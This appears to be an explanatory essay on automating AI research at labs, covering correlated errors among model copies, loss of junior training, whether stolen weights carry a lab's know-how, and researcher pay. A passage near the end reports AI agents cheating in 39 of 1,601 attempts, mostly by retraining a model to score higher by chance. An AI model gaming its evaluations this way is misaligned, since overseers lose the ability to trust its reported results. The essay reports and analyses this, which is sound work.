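People may also be needed to notice when research is wrong. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that automated alignment research could convince people that a dangerous system is safe, even if no agent is trying to deceive them. Copies of one model share training, so they are likely to make the same mistakes. A hundred agents that agree may therefore provide little more evidence than one, which would make a person who can spot their shared mistakes very valuable.

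Experienced researchers usually learned by doing the routine work that agents are taking over. One Anthropic employee said colleagues used to ask each other for small favours, such as help with a script, and called each request to Claude "a lost bid for human collaboration". If labs hire fewer beginners, or beginners learn less from their colleagues, experienced researchers could become scarcer in a few years even as total demand for researchers falls. The weapons laboratories faced a similar problem because a new designer needed five to ten years of practice.

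### Can a model hold a lab's know-how?

Anyone who copies the weights of a model that can do research also gets its research skill. Shawn Wang doubted that stealing GPT-4 would be enough to keep up with OpenAI without its engineers' experience. That doubt is less justified if the stolen model can do the engineers' job.

Some of this know-how has already passed to AI. Several OpenAI teams held office hours to help colleagues whose experiments had failed, but attendance fell during 2026, and one team has stopped holding them. At Anthropic, a routine upgrade started crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the cluster and very little explanation, and Claude traced the crashes to an obscure debugging setting in about two hours. Anthropic says this would normally take two or three days.

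Claude solved the problem by testing settings on Anthropic's own machines, so a copy of the weights wouldn't have contained the answer. Much of an automated researcher's knowledge may also be in shared records. When Chen and colleagues stopped the agents from reading one another's results on sycophancy, the share of the gap they closed fell from 23% to 17%. In a separate comparison, removing the initial review of earlier research reduced it from 29% to 21%. Each figure comes from a single run, so the differences could be partly luck. If they are real, someone who stole the model would also need the lab's notes.

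AI may make up for some kinds of tacit knowledge that a follower lacks more easily than others. A follower can already buy access to AI that does a good deal of skilled engineering. When a test measures success and each attempt takes half an hour, agents can discover most of the missing details themselves, so this kind of know-how should spread quickly.

AI agents, like people, struggle when nobody can measure quality in advance or each attempt takes months. A lab can train a model to raise a score, but there is no reliable score for choosing a research direction. Agents also have few examples to learn from when faults appear only in enormous training runs, and the leading labs hold most of those examples. These labs can train their internal models on the examples and sell only weaker models, so a follower that needs to match the leader would always be using AI researchers that lag behind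 the leader's.

Hidden failures slow learning too. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of the agents' 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, an agent trained the same model again, hoping to score higher by chance. But agents leave complete transcripts, so their failures are easier to find than those of an employee who keeps quiet, at least while agents still write down what they are doing.

A lab could also lose know-how by relying on its models. Another Anthropic employee said that on days when everything breaks, "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore." Weapons designers came to trust their codes more when tests stopped and older colleagues left. If a lab's staff no longer understood its training system, they would depend on AI to repair it and might not notice a faulty repair.

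### Bidding for people who may soon be replaceable

If Clark's forecast is right, researchers could lose much of their bargaining power within about two years. Some already worry about this change. The same Anthropic employee said that on days when everything works well, "I can't help but think nothing I do matters".

Labs haven't stopped bidding, though, and competitors hired several of Google's best-known researchers in the summer of 2026. This is less contradictory than it looks. Suppose a researcher is worth $20 million a year to a lab, and there is a 60% chance that AI will make the researcher worthless to it after two years. The expected value over four years is

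2 × 20 + 0.4 × 2 × 20 = $56 million,

compared with $80 million if there were no such risk. Even a high chance of complete replacement therefore lowers the value of a four-year contract by only 30%. The two years before automation might also be worth more than usual, if the first lab to automate its research gains a lasting lead.

Researchers have a similar reason to seek a large pay package now. Many can also profit from making themselves replaceable, because much of their pay is in company shares, which would probably rise in value if the company automated its research.
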